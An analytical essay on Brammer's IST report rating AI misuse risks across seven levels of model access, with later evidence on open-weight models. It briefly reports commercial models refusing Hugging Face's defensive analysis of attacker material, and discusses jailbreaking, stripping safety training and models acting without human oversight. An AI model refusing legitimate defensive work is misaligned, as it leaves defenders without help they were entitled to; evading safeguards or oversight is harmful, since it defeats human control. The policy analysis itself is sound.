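# Zoë Brammer on open-weight AI models

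## Brammer's work on open software and AI at the Institute for Security and Technology

Zoë Brammer is a technology policy researcher who worked on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and now works at Google DeepMind. Her report *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) is the main evidence of her views on open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In it she examines how the danger from a powerful AI model changes as its developer gives outsiders more access. She rates six kinds of risk at each of seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

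Brammer has degrees in international relations and economics from Clark University. The Institute for Security and Technology lists her in its online profile as a former Senior Associate for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies who worked on ransomware, open-source software and access to AI models. According to SXSW London's profile, she is Strategic Foresight Manager at Google DeepMind, where she helps decision-makers prepare for the long-term effects of advanced AI. The Foresight Institute says in its profile that she focuses on the future of AI for science. *Science 2030*, a later essay by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, is also set in that field and is about designing role-playing games for people who make decisions about AI. Brammer does not appear to have commented publicly on open weights since the 2023 report, and her current job is not evidence of a view either way.

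### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Brammer uses a stricter definition from the AI governance researcher Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who reserve the term for models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it turns an input into an output.

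Many commercial developers keep their models' weights private and offer access through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests and receive outputs. The developer can filter harmful requests, log activity and limit usage. If a new danger turns up, the developer can also cut off one user or all of them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. The term is more exact than "open source", which Brammer found companies using loosely. Meta, for instance, called LLaMA 2 open source, although its licence put conditions on the largest companies and forbade using LLaMA 2 to train other models. Brammer mostly uses the terms "downloadable" and "fully open".

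Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behavior. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the same weights can become a customer service bot or an automated cyberattack.

A developer loses control of an open model once a user downloads it. The user can run the file on a private machine, copy it and pass it on without contacting the developer. Closing the download page doesn't remove existing copies, and the developer can't make anyone switch to a corrected version. Brammer writes that after a fully open release it is "impossible for developer organizations to walk back a model's release". CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, quoted that line in its coverage of the report.

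Meta's first LLaMA model had already shown that a developer can lose control of a model it didn't intend to release to the general public. In February 2023, Meta offered the model for noncommercial research and granted access case by case. The weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests. Developers soon published variants, many based on earlier variants.

### Open-source software and the Log4j case

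Before the AI report, Brammer worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can use and build on. *Castles Built on Sand*, published in April 2023, sets out how to make this software more secure. Her three co-authors came from security: Silas Cutler analyses malware, Marc Rogers is a security researcher and hacker, and Megan Stifel was IST's chief strategy officer.

The four authors say open-source code spares developers from rewriting the same components, and they call it a key source of economic development and innovation in this century. They cite a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code makes up 70–90% of any modern piece of software, and a study by the industry body OpenUK estimating that it contributes $59 billion a year to the British economy. They complain that companies use the code but give little back. A firm that reviews its own code carefully will often add an open-source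 component to a product without rigorous review, and leave the upkeep to a small group of mostly unpaid developers.

Their main case is Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events. In 2013 it gained a feature that looked for a certain kind of reference in log lines and fetched whatever the reference pointed to. Few projects used this feature, but it let an attacker type a reference to a hostile server into a web form, for example. The victim's server would log the text, follow the reference, then download and run the attacker's code. The flaw was publicly visible for more than eight years before Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, reported it in November 2021. It was made public on December 9, and within a day criminals were using it to spread cryptocurrency miners and botnets.

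Although a fix was available almost immediately, nearly 65% of Log4j downloads in the weeks after disclosure were still of the vulnerable version. Four months later, the security firm Rezilion found that the share was still 36% on the main public repository for Java libraries. Many companies did not know that their products contained Log4j.

Brammer and colleagues therefore argue for what they call shared responsibility. Companies that build on open-source code should test it as they test their own, report bugs to the people who maintain it, and help with the maintenance. The US government should use its purchasing power to require this of its suppliers. Vendors should publish a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a product, so that customers can tell whether a vulnerability like the one in Log4j affects them. Brammer and colleagues also want lawmakers to reconsider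 who is legally liable for insecure software. None of these measures would restrict who may have the code, and they ask for licences that protect access to it.

As with open-source software, repairing an AI model does not fix the copies that people already have. But the owner of a vulnerable server normally wants the repair, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old version. In the AI report, Brammer makes her own comparison, writing that many forms of AI misuse are harder and more costly to defend against than software flaws, and that deepfakes and misinformation call for changes in society as well as in the models. Her support for open-source software, which she also shares with three co-authors, therefore does not establish her view of open weights.

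The same four people made the link to AI themselves in October 2023. Several US agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked the public for advice on open-source software security, and the four contributed to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Request for Information on Open-Source Software Security* (2023). Most of the submission restates *Castles Built on Sand*, but when the government asked which of the ideas would apply in other fields, the contributors discussed AI. They wanted tools that let AI vendors vouch for the security of their products and suppliers, along with more monitoring by volunteers and public-private partnerships. They also wrote that existing market incentives let developers "treat security as an afterthought" and spread new technology widely before anyone clearly understands its risks.

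That last complaint is about AI developers in general, including those that keep their weights private. It could apply to an open release, but the passage doesn't single those out, even though Brammer was by then managing IST's research on open-source AI as well as open-source software. The passage proposes changing economic incentives and does not call for limits on publishing weights.

### How IST made the access report

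Work on the AI report was already under way when that submission went in. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), it took six months and drew on research by IST's staff, interviews with experts, a survey of people at leading AI labs, think tanks and academic institutions, and closed meetings of a working group of AI developers, researchers and practitioners. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, paid for it. On October 30, 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. IST released its report six weeks later.

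Brammer drew the scale of access partly from earlier research, especially a paper by Irene Solaiman on ways of releasing generative AI, and partly from the working group. The table of ratings went through many rounds of debate and revision. It covers only risks because the project aimed to reduce harm, and Brammer discusses the benefits of openness separately.

Brammer acknowledges that where the literature had gaps, she relied on the working group's collective judgment rather than on research or data, and she said she would flag where she did so. One example is the claim that outsiders discover unplanned abilities in a model more often than its developers do. All her ratings for the risk that AI systems act without human oversight also rest on the group's judgment, because she knew of no study that had found such an outcome.

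The ratings are the estimates of a well-informed group at the end of 2023, and readers have little way to check them. Brammer does not say how many people answered the survey, or which ratings the group agreed on easily and which it disputed.

The members did not all approach the question from the same perspective. The report names fifteen contributors, and others took part on condition of anonymity. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the fifteen, told IST that nobody could say what models would be capable of a year later or how dangerous they would be.

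Elizabeth Seger also influenced Brammer, who took her definition of a foundation model and much of her account of what a model consists of from Seger's 2023 paper. *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a podcast interview by Hear This Idea, introduces the paper as an evaluation of the risks and benefits of open-sourcing such models and of other ways to reach the same goals. In an interview at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Seger argued that a developer can keep a model closed at first, study its effects and decide later whether to open it further. The interviewer, Wendell Wallach, replied that he worried total corporate control over large models would make inequality worse.

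The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert is also on the list. IST's release quotes neither Lambert nor Seger, and the report does not record what any one member argued for in the meetings. Brammer notes that members do not necessarily endorse everything in the report. Being listed therefore does not prove that a member agrees with a particular rating, and the report cannot be taken as the members' joint position.

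### What counts as Brammer's own position

The report is the best evidence of Brammer's views. She is its only author, and Mitchell (2023), in *Tech security group examines risks from increased access to AI foundation models*, also credited her with preparing it. However, she writes as "we" throughout, on behalf of IST, and thanks two senior colleagues, Steve Kelly and Philip Reiner, for guidance and strategy in the drafting. She also calls the conclusions preliminary. It is fair to attribute the arguments to her, but the report doesn't show whether she would have given all the same ratings if she had worked alone.

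Brammer's only personal statement on the subject is in IST's release, where she said the working group had realized early on that the usual framing of open versus closed "is not representative of the technical reality in the ecosystem". A developer can publish only a technical paper, sell access through an API, or let approved researchers download some of the files. Calling all of these "closed" or "open" hides the differences that affect risk.

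Brammer's claim is about how to describe AI models, and she doesn't specify in it what developers should release. People who agree with it can still disagree about policy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects the split between open and closed, but adds that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks.

The others quoted in the release spoke for themselves. David Evan Harris, a member of the working group, called for new policies to be adopted quickly around the world. Chloe Autio, an adviser to IST, praised the table of ratings for giving policymakers the nuance they needed. Reiner, IST's chief executive, promised further work on solutions. IST announced in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (February 2024) that the McGovern Foundation would support the next stage. Recommendations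 that IST has published since then are evidence of Brammer's views only where she signed them.

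## Seven levels of access and how the report rates their risks

Brammer calls her scale of seven levels a gradient of access. With six risks rated at each level, it yields 42 ratings in all.

### From fully closed to fully open

At level 0 (fully closed), outsiders have no access to the model, and the developer may also keep it from most of its own staff. Brammer's examples are DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen.

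At Level 1, paper publication, the developer keeps the model but publishes a technical paper about it, and so loses control over some of the knowledge behind it. The paper may describe the training process in detail. If it comes with the code that cleaned and labelled the training data, reproducing the weights takes less work. The people who gain most are those who can apply what is in the paper but could not have discovered it themselves, which Brammer calls the "Goldilocks zone".

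Levels 2 and 3 keep the model on the developer's servers. With query API access (level 2), users send requests and see only the output, as with an ordinary chatbot, and the developer keeps all the controls an API provides. With modular API access (level 3), users can also examine some of the model's components or learn how the developer trained it, which helps researchers work out why it gave a certain answer. The developer still logs what users do and stops them from fine-tuning the model, but they may learn enough to reverse-engineer it.

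From level 4 upwards, users have the files on their own machines. Gated downloadable access (level 4) requires users to register or apply, so the developer may know who they are and can ask them to accept terms of use. Meta released its language model OPT-175B this way. The developer can cancel a user's account but can't recall the files. At level 5, non-gated downloadable access, anyone can take the files without paying or accepting terms. The developer may be able to count downloads but knows little about who made them. At both levels the developer can hold back some components, while at level 6, fully open access, it releases them all.

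### What Brammer took from Solaiman and Shevlane

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had already set out six levels, based on how developers released generative AI systems between 2018 and 2022. They were fully closed, staged release, hosted access (through a web page, for example), API access, downloadable and fully open. Brammer added paper publication, replaced hosted and API access with her two API levels, and divided downloads into gated and non-gated. Solaiman had treated gating as a separate choice that developers could combine with hosting, an API or a download. She considered gating unreliable for downloads, because researchers pass files to colleagues and developers can't fully monitor this, but thought it was still a barrier.

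Brammer leaves out staged release, in which a developer releases a system in steps and uses the time between them to look for harm. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, starting in February with a version that had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and ending in November with one that had 1.5 billion. She mentions GPT-2 under level 3 instead, as an example of "structured access", a term she takes from the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane.

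But Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had said that GPT-2 should not count as an example of structured access, which he defines as letting people use a model while the developer controls what they do with it and prevents them from modifying or reproducing it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. OpenAI had shared copies of the smaller versions of GPT-2 first, and nothing stopped people from altering them. His example was GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its servers and offered to approved users through an API. Brammer's modular API level is close to what he had in mind, but the main example given for it, GPT-2, belongs with the downloadable models.

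### The six risks and their ratings

A race to the bottom occurs when competing developers cut corners on safety to release sooner. Malicious use includes fraud, disinformation, the surveillance of dissidents and attacks on infrastructure. Capability overhang means that a model has abilities its developer did not foresee, as when one user got ChatGPT to simulate an entire computer. Compliance failure means that laws, terms of use and technical safeguards stop working because nobody can enforce them. Taking the human out of the loop means that a model acts without a person checking its decisions, or improves or copies itself without oversight. Reinforcing bias means that a model with biased training data or a flawed design entrenches existing prejudice and inequality.

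Brammer also records where each risk comes from. She calls a risk upstream if it comes from the model or its developer, and downstream if it comes from what users do. The race to the bottom, capability overhang and bias are upstream, malicious use is downstream, and the other two are both. Her ratings are as follows:

| Risk | 0: Fully closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
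|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Taking the human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
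| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

### Why the ratings rise when users can download a model

Five of the six risk ratings go up between levels 3 and 4, when the model moves from the developer's servers to the user's. Capability overhang rises most, from low to medium-high. While the model is behind an API, the developer can notice an unexpected ability, restrict the inputs that trigger it or shut off access. Once people have downloaded the model, they can fine-tune it and build on each other's changes, which makes new abilities more likely, and the developer may never hear of them.

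The rating for compliance failure rises from low to medium for a similar reason. Up to level 3 the developer enforces its own rules, and after that it has to rely on users to follow them. The rating for taking the human out of the loop rises by the same amount, because someone could fine-tune a downloaded model to act without supervision. Brammer mentions Gorilla, a version of LLaMA that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had fine-tuned to operate other software without a person in the loop.

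The risk of malicious use rises more gradually. At level 2 a user can try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). At level 3 the user also learns something about how the model works. At level 4 the user has the model itself, and needs much less money and skill to adapt it. Brammer raises the rating by one step each time. Moving from a chatbot to a research API therefore raises the rating as much as moving from a research API to a download, even though only the download takes the model out of the developer's control. Ratings like these rank the levels but don't measure how much the risk increases between them.

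The risk of a race to the bottom rises and falls across the lower levels. Publishing a paper is rated medium because competitors can learn from it where to cut corners, while a query API is rated low because it reveals little. Once models are downloadable, the best one becomes the baseline that every developer has to beat. The high ratings at levels 5 and 6 depend on the assumption that the winner takes the whole market.

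The least convincing rating is the low-medium for capability overhang at level 1, which is higher than the rating for either kind of API. Brammer thinks outsiders are unlikely to detect unexpected abilities by reading a paper, but she rates the risk higher because the developer can't control what readers do with the information. That is a reason to worry about papers in general, but it has little to do with hidden abilities.

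### Moving one model from level 2 to level 6

If a company runs a chatbot through an API and then publishes the whole model, the malicious use rating goes from low-medium to high. Before the release, someone who wants the chatbot to write fraudulent emails has to get past its filters, and the company can block their account. Afterwards, the same person can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing and run it where the company can't see.

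The bias rating falls from high to medium. Through the API, any bias in the model could reach millions of people, and outsiders could not inspect the model to find the cause. After the release, outsiders can examine the model and its training data, and the company can correct what they find in a new version. But the company can't identify the people who are still running the old version, and Brammer thinks this largely cancels out the benefit of transparency.

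The other four ratings all go from low to high, so five risks rise and one falls. Brammer doesn't combine the six ratings or weigh them against each other, so this count shouldn't be treated as a score. The count also depends on how she divided up the risks. Compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop have identical ratings at every level, and both largely depend on how much control the developer still has.

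The bias rating also assumes that far fewer people use downloadable models, because running one takes expensive hardware. But a company can download a model and let other people use it online. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that people could use two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, through web interfaces run by the developer or by other companies. An open-weight model can therefore reach as many people as a closed chatbot, and by Brammer's reasoning its bias risk would then be higher than medium.

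### Where open-weight models fit

The scale has no separate level for models whose developers publish the weights but keep other parts private. Brammer writes that developers of downloadable models typically withhold some components, "such as the model's training datasets or model weights". Without the weights, a user has the model's design but nothing that it learned. But she also describes people running downloaded models on their own machines and removing their safety features, which requires the weights. Levels 4 and 5 therefore cover two very different kinds of release, those that include the weights and those that don't.

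Level 6, fully open, requires the developer to release every component. Solaiman had likewise held that a downloadable system is not fully open if the developer withholds something such as the training data. Brammer's two examples of fully open models are BLOOM and Mistral 7B. BLOOM, which the volunteer research group BigScience developed in the open, fits this definition reasonably well, but Mistral 7B does not, because the French company Mistral published the weights but not the training data.

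The same difficulty arises with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Anyone can download the weights without applying. DeepSeek also published a paper on its training methods but did not release the training data. By the report's definitions, R1 belongs at level 5. If Mistral 7B counts as fully open, however, R1 should be at level 6 too. The risks of malicious use, capability overhang, compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop are rated medium-high at level 5 and high at level 6. The race to the bottom is rated high and bias medium at both levels.

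For those four risks, the level 6 ratings suit R1 better. Brammer justifies them by saying that users can fine-tune a fully open model, that the developer can't revoke access and that nobody can enforce the rules. All of this is also true of R1, and none of it depends on the training data. To support the high rating for malicious use, she cites an experiment on a version of Llama 2, which by her definitions was not fully open either. Meta had published Llama 2's weights under a licence with conditions.

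Holding back a component does not necessarily make a release safer. Shevlane describes how Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Some people couldn't use it at all, while others found replacement code online and had the full chatbot. Legal conditions are a weak safeguard too. *Beyond the Binary* notes allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

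In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose replacing the single scale with separate assessments of each part of a system, including its data, model files, source code, documentation and infrastructure. R1 would then be classed as having open weights and closed training data. That is accurate, but the method doesn't rank releases from least to most open, so it can't be used to show risk rising with access.

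### How much the ratings can support

Brammer does not define what separates a medium risk from a medium-high one. She also treats uncertainty as a reason to raise a rating, so a high rating may mean either that a danger is well established or that little is known about it. The ratings for taking the human out of the loop rest on the working group's judgment alone, and those for capability overhang combine a little research with the group's consensus.

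She acknowledges that the scale is simplified and leaves out the timing of a release and any limits on distribution other than gating. Timing can matter a great deal, because a developer that waits six months before publishing the weights can use that time to test the model, and other companies may have released similar models by then.

The ratings also don't account for differences in ability between models. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, were about 400 times as large as others, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but models that differ so much in size are unlikely to be equally dangerous, even if their developers released them in the same way.

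### Later schemes

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues cite Brammer's report and argue that research on releases has paid too little attention to what happens afterwards. They distinguish whether a component is available from whether people can use it, which depends on resources such as hardware and money, on technical usability, and on whether the system is useful to a given group, for instance by working in its language.

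These differences can be large within a single level. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running DeepSeek v3, the model on which R1 is based, requires eight specialised chips costing at least $256,000 in total, plus servers. But DeepSeek also released smaller models trained to imitate R1, one of which can run on a personal computer. Brammer had pointed out that large models need expensive hardware and that smaller copies would reduce this obstacle, but her levels don't reflect these differences in hardware.

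Solaiman and colleagues also found that users could fine-tune all four of the models they compared, including the two closed ones. Customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's API, and doing so can override the model's safeguards even when they mean no harm. Fine-tuning through an API has no clear place on Brammer's scale, because level 3 gives users more insight into a model but does not let them change it. *Beyond Release* lists benefits and risks for each factor without rating them, and leaves developers and policymakers to weigh them.

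The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a table much closer to Brammer's in May 2026. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate different kinds of access for security risks such as model theft and jailbreaking. Like Brammer, they relied heavily on expert judgment, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They call their ratings "merely indicative".

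Unlike Brammer, they define their risk ratings. A risk is high if the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. They also distinguish reading a model's internal workings from changing them, and conclude that being able to change them is the most dangerous kind of access overall.

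The two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of jailbreaking as high for people who can only send queries, because jailbreaking is done through queries. Brammer also considers jailbreaking at this level of access, but she rates malicious use low-medium because she is judging how much harm is likely to follow. The RUSI table also covers only outside evaluators who test closed models. One of the main risks it lists is theft of the weights, which does not arise once the developer has published them.

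## Misuse weighed against benefits to research and competition

Brammer's ratings cover only risks, so they can't show whether releasing a model does more good than harm. She addresses that question in her conclusion, where she accepts that openness has benefits but argues that they take a lot of work to realise, that nobody can reverse a full release, and that developers can prevent a monopoly without giving up control of their models.

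### Scrutiny, reproducibility and competition

Brammer writes that people who favour wider access generally cite two benefits. Researchers can check each other's work and look for faults, which should make AI systems more secure. New companies also find it easier to compete, so a handful of firms are less likely to control the technology. She agrees that openness has already had these effects in many cases.

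Because the table omits these benefits, it is biased against open models. It rates five of the six risks higher for a fully open model than for a fully closed one, so a reader who looks only at the ratings will conclude that developers should release as little as possible. In Brammer's defence, evidence about the benefits is thin, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that few studies have measured the economic effects of open-weight models. But she raises risk ratings for uncertainty and gives no comparable credit to uncertain benefits.

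Her list of opportunities is also a poor guide to what openness adds. AI in general might bring the better cyber defence, faster scientific progress, economic development and higher quality of life she lists, and many people could get these benefits through an API. The benefits that depend on having the weights are narrower. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and build on a version that the provider can't change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires the weights.

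Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people who benefit from running their own models. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on their phones, even without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Large AI companies have little reason to serve either group. But these models are specialised, so their success is weak evidence for releasing the most powerful models.

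Reproducibility also takes more than weights. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can test such a model, but they can't repeat its training to find the source of a fault.

### Who has to act before a benefit or a harm occurs

Brammer next argues that harm comes more easily than benefit. Most of the benefits are downstream, so users, AI labs and regulators have to spend time and money before anyone gains. Most of the risks, she writes, are either at least partly upstream or involve misuse that one person or a small group can carry out, sometimes without significant new resources. For example, a model that finds software flaws makes a hospital safer only if staff use it, check the results and repair their systems, while a criminal needs just one unrepaired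 flaw.

The distinction between upstream and downstream doesn't support this argument well. A flaw in a model exists whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Bias, for example, is an upstream risk, and Brammer rates it highest for models behind an ordinary API. To decide on a release, a developer needs to know how much it would add to each risk, and the source of a risk doesn't determine that. Brammer also classifies malicious use as downstream, like most of the benefits.

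Her point about small groups is more persuasive, because one attacker can harm many people. But small groups can also produce benefits, as the Māori broadcaster did, and attacks take work. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that such an attack is only one step, because the attacker still has to set up a website that uses it and a Firefox user has to visit.

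Whether harm comes more easily also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Brammer notes that defenders can use AI to find and reduce vulnerabilities, but leaves the balance between the two, and how openness affects it, to a separate IST project. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, has since made an argument that would support her. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

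### Why irreversibility matters

The strongest part of Brammer's case is that a developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can open it later, but nobody can undo a full release. She adds that wide access weakens regulation. Rules aimed at developers lose force once users have unregulated copies, and no single government has authority over every developer. Her example is Falcon 40B, an open model from a research council in Abu Dhabi.

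According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove a model, and removal is a significant barrier to many casual misusers.

The example of Falcon also suggests an objection to Brammer's argument. If a developer in another country will soon release a comparable model, a company that keeps its weights private only delays the danger. The delay is still useful, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the harms and benefits of releasing weights, cautions that an attacker may lose less time than the gap between two releases, because the attacker may be able to switch to another tool. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to test a model thoroughly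 and wait before releasing it, but a weaker reason to withhold it once similar models are available.

### Whether controlled access can prevent a monopoly

Brammer writes that structured access, rate limits and gating can prevent a monopoly, as openness can, but she doesn't explain how. A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can send, which makes abuse harder but doesn't help a competitor get started. An API lets many firms build products on one model, but the developer still sets the price and decides who may use it. A gated download could help a rival by giving it the files, but the developer can't recall them afterward. The measures that keep the developer in control do the least to reduce its market power. Regulators could require developers to offer access on fair terms, though Brammer doesn't propose this.

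Researchers who rely on access to closed models have the same problem. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), which drew on interviews with researchers, found that the EU's AI Act required developers to assess risks but set no minimum conditions for public scrutiny. Proposals in Britain and the United States were non-binding and did not require outside access. In 2026, the RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues found that there was still no common framework for granting or revoking access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

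Dependence on commercial models can matter in an emergency. In July 2026, while responding to an attack on its own systems, Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's material. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the models refused, and the company then ran a copy of Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A developer could exempt trusted defenders from such refusals, but those defenders would need permission before an attack began.

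### The "winner takes all" assumption

Brammer thinks openness may prevent a monopoly but can also fuel a race to the bottom. Her high ratings for that risk assume a "winner takes all" market, in which a model that wins broad adoption gains market share and future profits at its competitors' expense. She notes that many expect the AI industry to settle on a few leading models, as happened with operating systems and cloud services. Companies in such a market lose a lot by coming second, so they are more tempted to cut corners.

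The two claims are hard to reconcile. If open models stop one company from taking the market, companies have less to gain from racing. Brammer could reply that companies will cut corners as long as they believe there will be a single winner, even if they are wrong. The risk would then depend on what companies believe, and she offers little evidence about that.

No open-weight developer has held a lasting lead since Brammer wrote. Alibaba's Qwen led the open models on a popular ranking in August 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot led, and Amazon had the best American open model.

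Closed models haven't taken the whole market either. *State of AI* (2026) found that by late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may not be typical. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

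Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI estimated that one long cybersecurity test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at a much lower price than its American rivals, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) asked how long US labs could keep charging top prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that this pressure falls mainly on the models, and less on the services that companies sell around them. A large company could therefore lose its lead in models and still dominate through its products and customer relationships.

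Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones, usually by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks.

| Measured by | Open models | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
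| Epoch AI | Best models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | About 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | About 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
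| *How far behind are open models* | Various | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on the published questions. The true gap may be larger than any of these figures, since labs have closed models that they haven't released.

Even so, a lead of three to ten months is short enough to give closed developers reason to hurry. A race to the bottom could therefore happen even if Brammer is wrong to assume that a single company will take the market. The measurements show how close the competition is, but not whether an open release has led any rival to cut corners.

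The market could also split. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which training a leading model costs at least $18 billion by 2030, up from about $1.5 billion in 2026, while matching the previous generation costs about $5 million. Cheap open models would then do most routine work, and a few companies would sell closed models to customers who need the best. Openness would prevent a monopoly over ordinary uses of AI but not over the most advanced ones.

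### Evidence of misuse since 2023

Brammer cites an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed Llama 2's safety training, and she concludes that such training can't prevent misuse once a model's weights are public. Later tests by AISI support her conclusion. AISI tested recent open models on cyberattacks and found that their safeguards barely hindered the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

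CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it seemed to resist jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models. That resistance is of limited use because anyone can fine-tune the model.

Open models are also getting better at attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if given initial access. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders,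 so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Lambert, who contributed to Brammer's report, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. He thought that even a leak of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October and a major theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, he largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. Neither the disclosures nor the theft shows how much open models contributed.

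The shortage of known misuse cases is only weak evidence that open models are safe. Developers can't see what people do with private copies, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. Brammer's claim that safety training fails on open models has held up well. Her claim that malicious use rises with access is plausible, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What Brammer proposes

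Brammer suggests that developers could control access through the methods described above, leading labs could make voluntary agreements, and regulators could hold developers and users liable for harm. She doesn't specify whether a developer should be liable for what someone else does with a modified copy. The next phase of IST's project was to work out which measures would be most effective.

Brammer does not call for a ban on open weights, an idea that Washington debated and rejected in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla. She also does not set a capability level above which developers should keep weights private. Her argument for caution therefore applies equally to a cassava model on a farmer's phone and to GLM-5.3, although an attacker could do far more damage with GLM-5.3.

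## Comparison with open-source advocates and the 2024 NTIA inquiry

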